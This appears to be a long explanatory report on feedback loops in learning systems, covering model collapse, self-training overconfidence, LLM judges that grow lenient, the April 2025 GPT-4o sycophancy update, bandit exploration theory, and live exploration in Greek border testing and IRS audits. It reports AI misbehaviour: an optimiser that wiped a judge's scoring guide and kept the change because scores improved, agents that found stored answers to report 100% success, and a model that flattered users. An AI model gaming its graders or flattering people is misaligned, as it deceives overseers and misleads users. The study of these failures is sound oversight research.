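Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection are about a rare disease. Each new model trains on 200 texts written by the previous one and writes about each topic exactly as often as it appears in those texts. On average, two of the 200 texts are about the disease, but there is a 13% chance that none are. If that happens, no later model will write about it. By the fifth round, the chance that the topic has disappeared is a little over half. A topic that makes up 20% of the texts has almost no chance of disappearing in that time.

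If the developers test the fifth model on generated text, the test contains nothing about the disease either, so a model that has lost the topic gets a perfect score. The loss shows up only on text from outside the loop, such as a test set saved from the original collection. The example leaves out much of what models do in practice, such as applying what they know about one topic to another, so it doesn't show how fast real models lose rare cases.

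Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse for the damage caused by repeatedly training models on generated data. In 2024 they reported that indiscriminate training on such data erases the tails of the original distribution, which contain its rare cases. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that, for a simple statistical model of language, collapse is unavoidable when each model trains only on generated data.

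The loss can also start at the centre of a rare category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained image generators on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories, and added random noise to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Counting the bags would not have revealed this decline, because the noise had turned some other items into images that the classifier took for bags, while making the actual bags less typical. The main experiments used only 128 training examples per round, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

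### Keeping real data in the mix

The main reply to these results is that developers rarely discard old data. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that collapse can be avoided if generated data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. Later work mostly supports this. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when generated data replace all existing data, and accumulation as stable in the long run. Seddik and colleagues estimate how much generated data a mixture can contain before collapse begins.

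Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* notes that definitions vary, and counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could pass that test on average and still have lost information about rare cases, such as an uncommon disease.

Hardt, whose work on retraining and stable signals also covers language models, gives an exact condition for when the influence of the starting model fades. Real text acts as the stable signal. Let the gap be the difference between the model's next-word probabilities and those in real text. If each round's training data mix fresh real text with text from the latest model, then

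new gap = (1 − share of fresh real text) · old gap

With 20% real text in every round, the gap falls to about a tenth of its original size after ten rounds. The gap still closes eventually if the share of real text shrinks towards zero, provided that the shares add up to infinity. This happens with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains forever.

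Keeping all the old data makes this much slower. If 10% of the text added in each round is real, the pool has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. The old texts about the rare disease protect the topic from disappearing. But if there is drift, such as doctors adopting a new treatment, the old texts and all the generated texts based on them will outnumber the new ones for a long time.

Hardt's formulas assume that each round has unlimited data and that every relevant context keeps appearing. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output would not change at all, but the model in the earlier example loses topics because each round has only 200 texts. The condition therefore shows when a model keeps no trace of its starting state, but it doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive.

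It also requires real text, and nobody can reliably separate real text from generated text on the web. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that collapse can be avoided without separating them, but only for a model that estimates a normal distribution. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect generated text in training data, warns that a language model can stay fluent while getting facts wrong, so generated text may look fine to a reader.

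### More confident, and no more accurate

A model's confidence can be used to detect errors. A company might, for example, send only uncertain answers to a human reviewer. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured how self-training affects this signal. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 quiz questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated the process for five rounds. Then they tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

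Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. Confidence rose and, after correcting for the model's initial overconfidence, ended about five percentage points above accuracy. Of the 120 answers the model was most confident about, 104 were right at the start and about 96 after five rounds. If the company's reviewers had skipped those answers, they would have missed about 24 errors instead of 16.

Sumit and colleagues could undo most of the rise in confidence without knowing any correct answers, by rescaling the model's probabilities until its average uncertainty matched that of the corrected starting model. But rescaling generally can't repair how the model ranks its answers, so the extra errors among the highest-ranked answers would remain. Rescaling also relies on the starting model's calibration still being right, which drift could change.

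Self-training doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Random samples of a model's own predictions match what it already predicts, so training on them doesn't change it on average. The standard procedure differed by training on each answer twice and leaving out unlikely words when generating answers, and the model's uncertainty about its own answers fell by 60% over four rounds. In a single run without either difference, its uncertainty stayed flat. Replacing half of the generated answers with correct ones, the usual defence against collapse, made the model underconfident instead.

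### Models graded by related models

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, since people can't check them all. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how well such a judge catches errors when a model trains on its own verdicts. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to prefer answers like those it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

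Zhou also had other models judge the answers, to see whether they would catch the errors.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 65% | 91% |
| A larger Qwen3 model | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, from another developer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, from another developer | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, Llama and Gemma, if all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

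The model's own judge caught about a third of the errors before training and less than a tenth afterwards. An unchanged copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers, so much of the decline in detection came from the answers becoming more convincing. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

Zhou prevented the model from reasoning before it answered, to make the task hard. With reasoning, accuracy was around 80% and the gap between accepted and correct answers was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the risk is greatest on tasks that a model still usually gets wrong.

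Zhou tested a remedy in which the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading. The judge then accepted only 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it worked through the problem with the other answer in view. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found limits to this remedy using stronger models on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the programs, and Claude Opus 4.8, from the same developer, graded them. An automated search kept the two highest-scoring programs from each batch of eight and used them to produce the next batch.

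One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well but failed hidden tests. The best-scoring program merged the range 1–2 with 3–4, although they don't touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to solve the task first, no faulty program scored well. On another task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and solving the task first raised the number of faulty programs that scored well from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The problem didn't appear on the other two tasks, because Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start.

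Only 4 of the 96 programs written for the first task scored well but failed the hidden tests when the judge was a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku could solve that task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in one of three. The result depended on whether the judge made the same mistake as the programs. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a similar pattern. A model picked the better of two answers 87.7% of the time on queries where it could correct a faulty answer on its own, but 72.2% of the time on queries where it had needed a user's feedback.

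Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Both results suggest that better models will not automatically make better independent checks, though neither shows that a feedback loop caused the overlap.

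*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, provides the closest evidence from live systems. Wahi spent months running programs that automatically rewrote other models' instructions, mainly for reviewing legal and commercial documents. In an early prototype, one program replaced a judge model's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable scores, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. The default happened to be closer to the reference scores, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the program kept the change. In another case, agents found stored copies of the answers and scored 100% when their real success rate was 68%. The report shows that these failures happen in practice, but it can't show how common they are because it covers only one developer's systems and small test sets.

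### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

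The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much the ratings contributed.

Before the launch, the new version generally did well on fixed sets of questions, though none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company weighed their impressions against the test and trial results and launched the update. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

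This was partly a loss of detection. OpenAI's user trials rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also been trained to increase, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in the trials too. But it was mainly a case of a discounted signal, because OpenAI had the warning and gave it too little weight. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the launch, whereas the lender can't learn how refused applicants would repay without lending to some of them. The problem also followed a single update rather than many rounds of retraining, and OpenAI noticed it within days.

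OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, take hands-on testing more seriously and let some users try new versions early. It also said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials looked good. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might catch flattery that people tire of, but the ratings would still come from people the model had influenced. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

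### When a model chooses what to learn from

Selective labels can also arise when training a language model. In one training method, a model attempts each practice problem several times and learns from the difference between its successes and failures. It learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail, so developers can save computing time by having a smaller model predict which problems are worth attempting. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* that this smaller model, the gate, censors its own training data.

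Suppose the gate rejects a problem because the main model always used to fail it. The main model has since improved and would now succeed 30% of the time, so a set of eight attempts would have a 94% chance of including both successes and failures. This improvement is a form of drift, and it goes undetected because the gate never sends the problem to the main model.

Making the gate choose more randomly among the problems it accepts would not help, because it would still reject the same ones. Wang and colleagues propose attempting a random sample of the rejected problems at a known rate, so that developers can weight the results to represent the whole pool. They argue from the structure of the system and the analogy with selective labels, and do not measure how much a working gate misses. They also do not establish how large the sample must be while the main model keeps changing.

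## How much exploration theory says is needed

A lender deciding how many of its 3,000 refused applicants to approve at random each month should consider how much it learns from each loan, how much the loan costs, and how much it loses while it doesn't know that the group has become safer.

### Evidence per loan

Suppose the lender approves 1% of the group by lottery, or 30 applicants a month, to find out whether their default rate has fallen from 15% to 5%. A repayment has a probability of 0.95 at the new rate and 0.85 at the old one, so it adds ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.1112 to the evidence for a change. A default adds ln(0.05/0.15) = −1.0986. The unit of these natural logarithms is the nat. If the rate really has fallen to 5%, the average evidence per loan is

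0.95 · 0.1112 − 0.05 · 1.0986 ≈ 0.0507 nats

The lender can keep a running total of this evidence, as in the CUSUM detector. Suppose the lender sets the alarm to go off when the likelihood ratio reaches 1,000, or a total of ln 1,000 = 6.91. Reaching that total takes about 6.91/0.0507 = 136 outcomes, or four and a half months of random approvals. With this threshold, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 outcomes, or 33 months.

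The lender also has to wait for the outcomes. If it takes a year to see whether a loan defaults, the alarm comes about sixteen and a half months after the change. Approving more applicants shortens only the first four and a half months.

This calculation is close to the best case because it assumes the lender knows both default rates in advance. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) rejects CUSUM for this reason and compares average outcomes within a sliding window instead. If the default rate fell only to 10%, the running total above would tend to go down, so the lender would get an alarm only by chance. A test designed for a fall to 10% would need about 634 outcomes, or 21 months of random approvals.

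### The cheapest amount of exploration

Let c be the average loss on an exploratory case and m the number of such cases per period. Changes arrive at a rate of r per period, and each costs h per period until the lender detects it. If the alarm threshold is L and each case provides K nats of evidence, detection takes L/(mK) periods. The average cost per period is therefore

c·m + r·h·L/(m·K)

The first term rises with m and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest amount of exploration:

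m = √(r·h·L/(c·K))

If the lender's loans break even at its 10% cutoff and profit falls linearly with the default rate, a loan at 15% risk loses as much as a loan at 5% risk earns. Each random approval costs c before the change, and each month of refusing the whole group costs 3,000c after it. If such a change happens once every five years, r is 1/60 per month and the best m is about 82.

| Random approvals a month | Months of approvals needed to detect the change | Cost of exploring, per month | Average cost of delay, per month | Total |
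|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.6 | 10c | 681c | 691c |
| 30 | 4.5 | 30c | 227c | 257c |
| 82 | 1.7 | 82c | 83c | 165c |
| 300 | 0.5 | 300c | 23c | 323c |

On these assumptions, a 1% lottery is too small. No lender knows r or h exactly, but m doesn't need to be very precise, because doubling or halving the best m raises the total by only 25%.

Waiting a year for repayment adds an average of 600c a month, whatever the value of m. This is more than three times the lowest total in the table. A lender with slow outcomes might therefore save more by finding an early sign of default, such as a missed first instalment, than by making more random loans.

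The lender could also make the random loans smaller. With loans a quarter of the usual size, c would be a quarter as large, the best m would double, and the cost of exploration and detection delay would halve. This assumes that people repay small loans as reliably as large ones. Controlled sensing is the engineering term for the general problem of choosing which measurements to take, and here it means finding cases with a low ratio of c to K.

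The 3,000 may not all change together. If they form ten separate groups of 300, each changing once every five years, the lender needs about 26 random approvals a month in each group, or 261 in all. The total cost is √10 times as high, and detecting a change in any one group takes about five months of approvals.

### When ordinary operation is informative

Theorists usually ask how fast regret grows with the number of decisions, T. Regret is the total loss from not taking the single best action throughout or, in a changing world, the best action at each moment. The table gives the main rates without constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

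| Situation | Growth of regret | Size when T is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The best action also provides the information needed to improve it | log T | 14 |
| The best action may teach nothing, or rejected options may change a few times | √T | 1,000 |
| Demand drifts gradually, within a fixed limit | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| The system never corrects its mistake | T | 1,000,000 |

An electricity retailer that knows how strongly its customers respond to price, but not their overall level of demand, can learn that level from sales at any price. *An online learning approach to dynamic pricing for demand response* (2014) shows that regret then grows only as log T.

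*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, October 2026) proves a similar result for controllers of systems that change. In the earlier example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the best rule sets k = a/b = 1.8, which leaves only noise in the output. If b then drops to 0.25, 45% of each deviation carries over to the next step, and the variance of the output rises to 1.25 times that of the noise. The controller can detect this rise without a test signal by averaging recent squared outputs. It uses random inputs only at the start and after an alarm, to estimate a and b.

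Regret is then proportional to (N + 1) log T, where N is the number of changes. The proof requires the engineer to know the noise variance and the smallest rise in output variance that a change can cause, and it requires changes to be far enough apart. The controller would miss a change in (a, b) from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.72, 0.4) because a/b stays at 1.8, but missing it does not increase regret because the old rule is still the best one.

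The guarantee does not extend to controllers that must also keep their inputs small. Madhusudanarao and Singh note that regret for these controllers grows as √T when the system is unknown, even if the system never changes.

### When the best action teaches nothing

A seller whose best price may be uninformative has to give up revenue to learn, and its regret can then grow no slower than √T, even if demand never changes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, find the same rate when buyers misreport their details to get a lower price. A seller that ignores the misreporting has regret proportional to T. Their policy starts by charging random prices, which don't depend on what buyers report, so buyers have no reason to lie. Exploration therefore improves the quality of the data as well as its variety.

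Rejected options can also change unobserved. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward of that option. If the reward distributions stay fixed, good algorithms try inferior options only about log T times in T rounds. That is about 14 times in a million rounds, which leaves gaps averaging some 70,000 rounds. If rewards can change, an inferior option may become the best one during such a gap. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove that any policy with logarithmic regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best option) under fixed distributions has regret of at least order T/log T when the distributions change. They also prove that no policy can guarantee less than order √T in that setting.

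Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, prove a more detailed lower bound. With A options and N changes, worst-case regret is at least of order √(A·N·T). The lender's cost formula has a similar shape. With N changes in T periods, r is N/T, and the lowest total cost over all T periods is

2·√(c·h·L·N·T/K)

Huang and colleagues come close to the lower bound by combining an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector and forced exploration. At regular intervals, the system tries every option once, regardless of which one the algorithm would select. When the detector raises an alarm for any option, the system discards all its data and starts again. The proof assumes that changes are far enough apart to detect, although the method also worked in simulations where they weren't.

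A good growth rate does not guarantee a useful detector. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of MASTER, an earlier method with strong theoretical guarantees. The analysis found that MASTER's test for changes would not raise an alarm in any run shorter than 143 billion rounds.

Forced exploration is unnecessary in some cases. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) describes a proposal to drop it when all options change at the same time, because the option in use reveals the change. Another method omits it when rewards can only fall. For example, a lender that knew its refused applicants could only become riskier would have no reason to keep checking them.

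The right amount of forced exploration normally depends on the number of changes, which nobody knows in advance. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) gets close to the best possible rate without knowing that number, using a schedule in which exploration becomes less frequent. Exploration can become less frequent without stopping. If its frequency falls in proportion to 1/√t, for example, the total number of exploratory trials keeps growing in proportion to √t.

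### Old data can cancel out new evidence

Exploring regularly is not enough if the system gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose the lender runs its 1% lottery for five years, makes 1,800 random loans and sees 15% default. The default rate then falls to 5%. If the lender averages all the results, the average takes another five years and 1,800 loans to reach its 10% cutoff. Doubling the lottery from the start wouldn't shorten the delay, because it would also double the number of old loans.

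ε-greedy is a simple algorithm that picks a random option in a fixed share ε of rounds and the option with the best average in the rest. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, prove that its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least T/8 for any ε. In their example, one option always pays 0.5, while another pays 0 until about halfway and 1 afterwards. With a small ε the algorithm takes too long to detect the change, and with a large ε it spends too many rounds exploring.

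An algorithm can avoid this extreme by using only its most recent results. However, a short window discards the evidence against rejected options, so the algorithm keeps retrying them, while a long window delays its response to change. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a standard sliding-window algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3) for any window length, even with at most one change. Other algorithms achieve regret of roughly √T on the same problems.

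### Gradual drift

Keskin and Zeevi, in *Chasing Demand*, find that gradual changes are harder to handle than sudden ones. Their main example is a bank that can easily experiment with prices because it can quote each borrower a different interest rate.

Suppose demand changes slightly 100 times in a million sales, and each change moves the best price by about 0.1. Revenue is nearly flat around its peak, so the old price loses only about 0.1² = 0.01 per sale. A seller who misses a change loses about 100 over the 10,000 sales before the next one, but experimenting enough to notice such a small change also costs about 100. Either way, the seller loses about 10,000 over all 100 changes, which is T^(2/3), where T is the number of sales.

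Keskin and Zeevi therefore advise the seller to test two fixed prices at regular intervals and estimate demand only from recent tests, or give older tests less weight, rather than try to detect every small change. The share of T sales used for tests falls as T^(−1/3), to about 1% for a million sales. If changes are sudden and the seller knows their minimum size, it can compare average demand across short blocks of tests and restart its estimates when the difference signals a change. Regret then grows only as √T·log T.

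*Structured Dynamic Pricing* achieves √T regret even with some gradual drift, but it limits changes in price sensitivity more strictly. It limits the sum of the changes, while *Chasing Demand* limits the sum of their squares. For the 100 changes of 0.1, the squares add up to 1, but the changes add up to 10, and this sum grows with T. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) covers a seller who doesn't know the form of the demand curve or how much it will drift. The seller doesn't have to decide in advance how much past data to use, but the guarantee is weaker, with regret of up to order T^(7/9) for a fixed amount of drift, or about 46,000 for a million sales.

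The best amount of exploration can change abruptly with circumstances, rather than smoothly as the square-root formula suggests. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) studies a monopolist whose demand curve switches at random. Depending on how often demand switches and how much the firm values future profit, the best policy is either to experiment heavily and track demand well or to experiment moderately and track it poorly. A small change in either factor can make the best policy jump from one to the other.

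### How large a holdout set should be

Hospitals need a different kind of exploration, a holdout set of randomly chosen patients who are treated without guidance from the risk score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) works out how large the set should be.

If a hospital scores a million patients a year, it has three losses to balance. Patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, a small set makes the next score less accurate for everyone else, and the score becomes outdated between updates. Ignoring constants, the hospital can balance these losses by updating the score 100 times a year and holding out 100 patients each time, or 10,000 a year. Counting one unit of loss per held-out patient, the first loss is 10,000 units a year. If the other two are each about one hundredth of a unit per patient, they also come to about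 10,000 units each. For N patients, the total loss grows as N^(2/3).

Without a holdout set, cost grows at least in proportion to N. A score that the hospital never updates becomes outdated for everyone, and a score retrained on all patients learns from outcomes that the previous score has changed.

The N^(2/3) rate depends on updating more often as N grows. If the time between updates is fixed, total loss grows in proportion to N even with a holdout set, because drift between updates affects everyone. The theorem also leaves out the wait for outcomes, which would make 100 updates a year useless for many conditions. It assumes that risks drift gradually, that prediction error falls in proportion to the size of the holdout set, and that the loss from using a score is proportional to its squared error.

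Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a holdout set beats any method that leaves a lasting error in the score. They also argue, but do not prove, that every method without a holdout set leaves such an error in complex settings. Good treatment records could be an alternative if similar patients sometimes receive different care. Using patients who received a score but no treatment isn't enough, because they are not typical.

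Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They consider a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score updated every five years, so N is 400,000. The best holdout set has an estimated 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total. These women would receive care under ordinary guidelines.

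The researchers expect 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. Their figures imply that withholding the score from some patients would cause roughly 15 to 35 of these, while giving nobody a score would lead to about 600 to 1,200 more cases. They did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size.

They chose this size for retraining, not for detecting drift, and their method holds the women out shortly before each update. If the hospital spread them over the five years instead, it would hold out about 171 a month. Detecting a doubling of risk from 2.4% to 4.8% with the lender's threshold would require about 722 outcomes, which would take just over four months of pregnancies plus the wait for the results. A change in a small subgroup would take much longer to detect.

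### Substitutes for deliberate exploration

Exploration is sometimes unnecessary because ordinary cases vary enough. Research on "exploration-free" bandits shows that a learner can do well by always choosing the option that looks best, provided each option looks best in some cases. The lender might refuse most people with short employment histories but lend to those with large savings. If short histories became less risky, defaults among these borrowers would fall, and the lender could lower its risk estimate for the people it refuses too. This assumes that a short history has the same effect whatever a person's savings. If only people without savings became safer, the lender would miss the change.

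**Lenient and strict decision-makers.** Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random. Out of every 100 applicants, a strict officer approves 70, of whom 4% default. A lenient officer approves the same kinds of people plus ten more with a 15% risk of default. The strict officer has 2.8 defaults and the lenient one has 4.3, so the bank can attribute the extra 1.5 to the ten additional loans. If the risk of those ten falls to 5%, the lenient officer's default rate among approved loans drops from 5.4% to 4.1%, while the strict officer's stays at 4%.

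This comparison works only if the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, and if officers don't affect repayment in other ways, such as by offering different terms. It can't reveal changes among applicants whom every officer refuses. It also stops working if the bank replaces its officers' judgement with a single model and cutoff, because leniency then no longer varies.

A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30% can keep checking whether the treatment works by comparing patients just above and just below that cutoff, provided that nothing else changes at 30% and staff don't adjust scores to get patients treated. This comparison would miss a change that affected only patients at 60% risk. The lender can't make the same comparison because it has no outcomes for people it rejects. It could temporarily raise its cutoff from 10% to 11%, and a loan at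 11% risk would lose only a fifth as much as one at 15%. This would help with the 3,000 only if their risk changed along with that of people near the cutoff.

An organisation can also release a new model in stages. If a bank introduces it in half its branches first, the difference between the two halves shows the model's effect, as long as both halves would otherwise have followed the same trend. The comparison ends when every branch has the new model, so it can't show later changes. It also shows nothing about applicants whom both models refuse.

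Outside data can cover people the system never acts on. The lender might buy credit records to see how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, just as police departments can use victim surveys to learn about unreported crime. But borrowers may repay differently when the interest rate or loan size differs, and the applicants who found another lender may be safer than those who didn't. If every lender refuses the same people, the lender can't learn from these records how they would repay. Victim surveys don't have this problem, but a yearly survey adds an average of six months to the delay and misses changes in areas too small for its sample.

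## What exploration has cost in live systems

The losses in the last section were calculated from formulas and invented numbers. Some organisations have explored in live systems, and a few have published enough information to estimate how much they lost by doing so.

### Border tests in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders but could test only about one arriving household in six for COVID-19. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed Eva and describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. Travellers filled in a form at least 24 hours before they arrived, and Eva sorted them into types, mostly by country. It then estimated from recent tests what share of each type was infected.

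This was a closed loop with selective labels, and infection rates could jump within days. A system that tested only the types it had already rated as risky would soon have had no recent data on the others.

Eva therefore gave each type a score that rose with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of the estimate. If two countries had the same estimated rate, one based on 5,000 tests and the other on 200, the country with 200 tests got the higher score. Each test made the estimate more certain and lowered the score, until another type had the highest score. Eva also discarded results more than 16 days old and added some uncertainty back every day. The designers tuned this so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight.

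Eva's designers describe 500 tests as roughly enough to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% with high probability. That seems optimistic, because 500 tests find two or more infections only 71% of the time at a rate of 0.5%, and 9% of the time at 0.1%. Eva improved its estimates by borrowing data from similar countries, but this pulls an unusual country's estimate towards the average, which makes a sudden rise in one country harder to notice.

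To measure the loss from exploration, Bastani and colleagues counted a test as exploratory if a system that only followed the current estimates would have given it to someone else. After a surge in mid-August, when Greece changed its travel rules, about 40% of tests were exploratory. By the same estimates, the infection rate among the people tested was about 20% lower than it would have been without exploration. Dividing 20% by 40% gives an average loss per exploratory test of about half the infections that an average targeted test would have found. The loss was limited because many exploratory tests went to types with moderate risk.

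A better-known result is that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have in August and September. This ratio measures how much targeting helped, not how many infections Eva missed by exploring, since random testing is all exploration. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October, when fewer people travelled and Greece could test 31% of arrivals instead of 18%. Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so the researchers estimated its results by weighting Eva's tests according to each traveller's chance of being tested. They could do this because Eva had tested some travellers of nearly every type.

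Exploration also helped Greece decide which countries' travellers should need a negative test before arrival. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early on this information kept out extra infected travellers equal to 6.7% of those Eva caught in the peak season. That alone would not make up for a 20% loss, which means missing one infection for every four caught. The larger benefit was presumably better targeting in later weeks, but measuring it would have required a second system that didn't explore.

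Public data could not have replaced the tests. Models trained on countries' reported cases, deaths and testing were hardly better than chance at identifying countries where more than 0.5% of travellers were infected. Reported cases also typically lagged nine days behind infections among travellers.

Slow results can make exploration more wasteful. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain that laboratories took up to two days to return results, and that an ordinary algorithm would keep ordering tests for the same uncertain type of traveller in the meantime. They replayed the decisions for 1 September with such an algorithm. It tested over half the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per thousand, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. Eva avoided this by treating each test as if the expected result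 had already come back, which reduced the uncertainty in the estimated infection rate without changing the estimate itself.

Some of the officials and scientists involved at first thought exploratory tests were wasteful. Bastani and colleagues used charts of the uncertainty around each country's estimate to explain why the tests were needed. The charts showed that a country with a moderate estimated rate might actually be risky.

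### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has explored for much longer. Between 2006 and 2011 it audited 12,756 to 14,656 randomly selected tax returns a year, or about one in 10,000. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) analysed these audits with the agency in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. In each of those years, 54% to 56% of the audits led to no change in the tax owed. In 2008, about 8,200 people went through an almost line-by-line examination that left their tax unchanged. By 2014 the share of audits that led to no change had fallen to 47%.

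The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that helps choose returns for its ordinary audits. It does not train that model on the ordinary audits, so the model's choices never affect its training data. A lender could break the feedback loop in the same way, by training only on loans it had granted by lottery, but it would have to ignore everything it learned from its other borrowers.

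The IRS repeats the exercise every year, so it can also detect drift. Average under-reporting per return, weighted to represent all taxpayers, rose from $964 in 2006 to $1,218 in 2014. Some of this 26% rise must be inflation, but the IRS could not have measured the rise reliably from ordinary audits alone, because their results also change whenever the agency changes which returns it targets.

Henderson and colleagues asked whether a single set of audits could both collect revenue and measure under-reporting. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and let several algorithms choose 600 returns a year to audit. Each algorithm chose at random for the first two years and got its results a year late.

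One algorithm always picked the returns with the highest predicted under-reporting. Another made most of its picks that way but chose about 10% at random. A third, adaptive bin sampling, grouped returns by predicted under-reporting, favoured the groups with higher predictions and chose at random within each group. Every return had a known chance of selection, so the researchers could weight the results to represent everyone.

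| How the algorithm chose audits | Extra tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a small random sample | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

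Random audits alone would have given up 71% of the revenue. The two mixed methods gave up about 5%, which is within the margin of uncertainty.

Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bin sampling because its estimates are unbiased, which is a policy priority for the IRS. But with only 600 audits a year, those estimates are very noisy. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 31% for adaptive bin sampling, 19% for auditing only the highest predictions, and 10% for the method with a small random sample. An estimate with a 31% error could easily miss the rise in under-reporting between 2006 and 2014. However, the method with the random sample relies on a model to fill in the returns it doesn't audit, and that model can be wrong about groups it has little data on.

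The algorithm that never explored on purpose found the most tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it explored by accident, because its predictions were imprecise and the mix of returns changed from year to year. They warn that accidental exploration may not be enough in the full population, which is thousands of times larger.

### Loans and payments that skip the model

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) used data from Kreditech, a German online lender that had granted some loans without scoring the applicants. These loans made up 1,967 of 59,593 applications, or 3.3%. Their default rate was 1.7 times the rate among borrowers the lender had accepted in the usual way.

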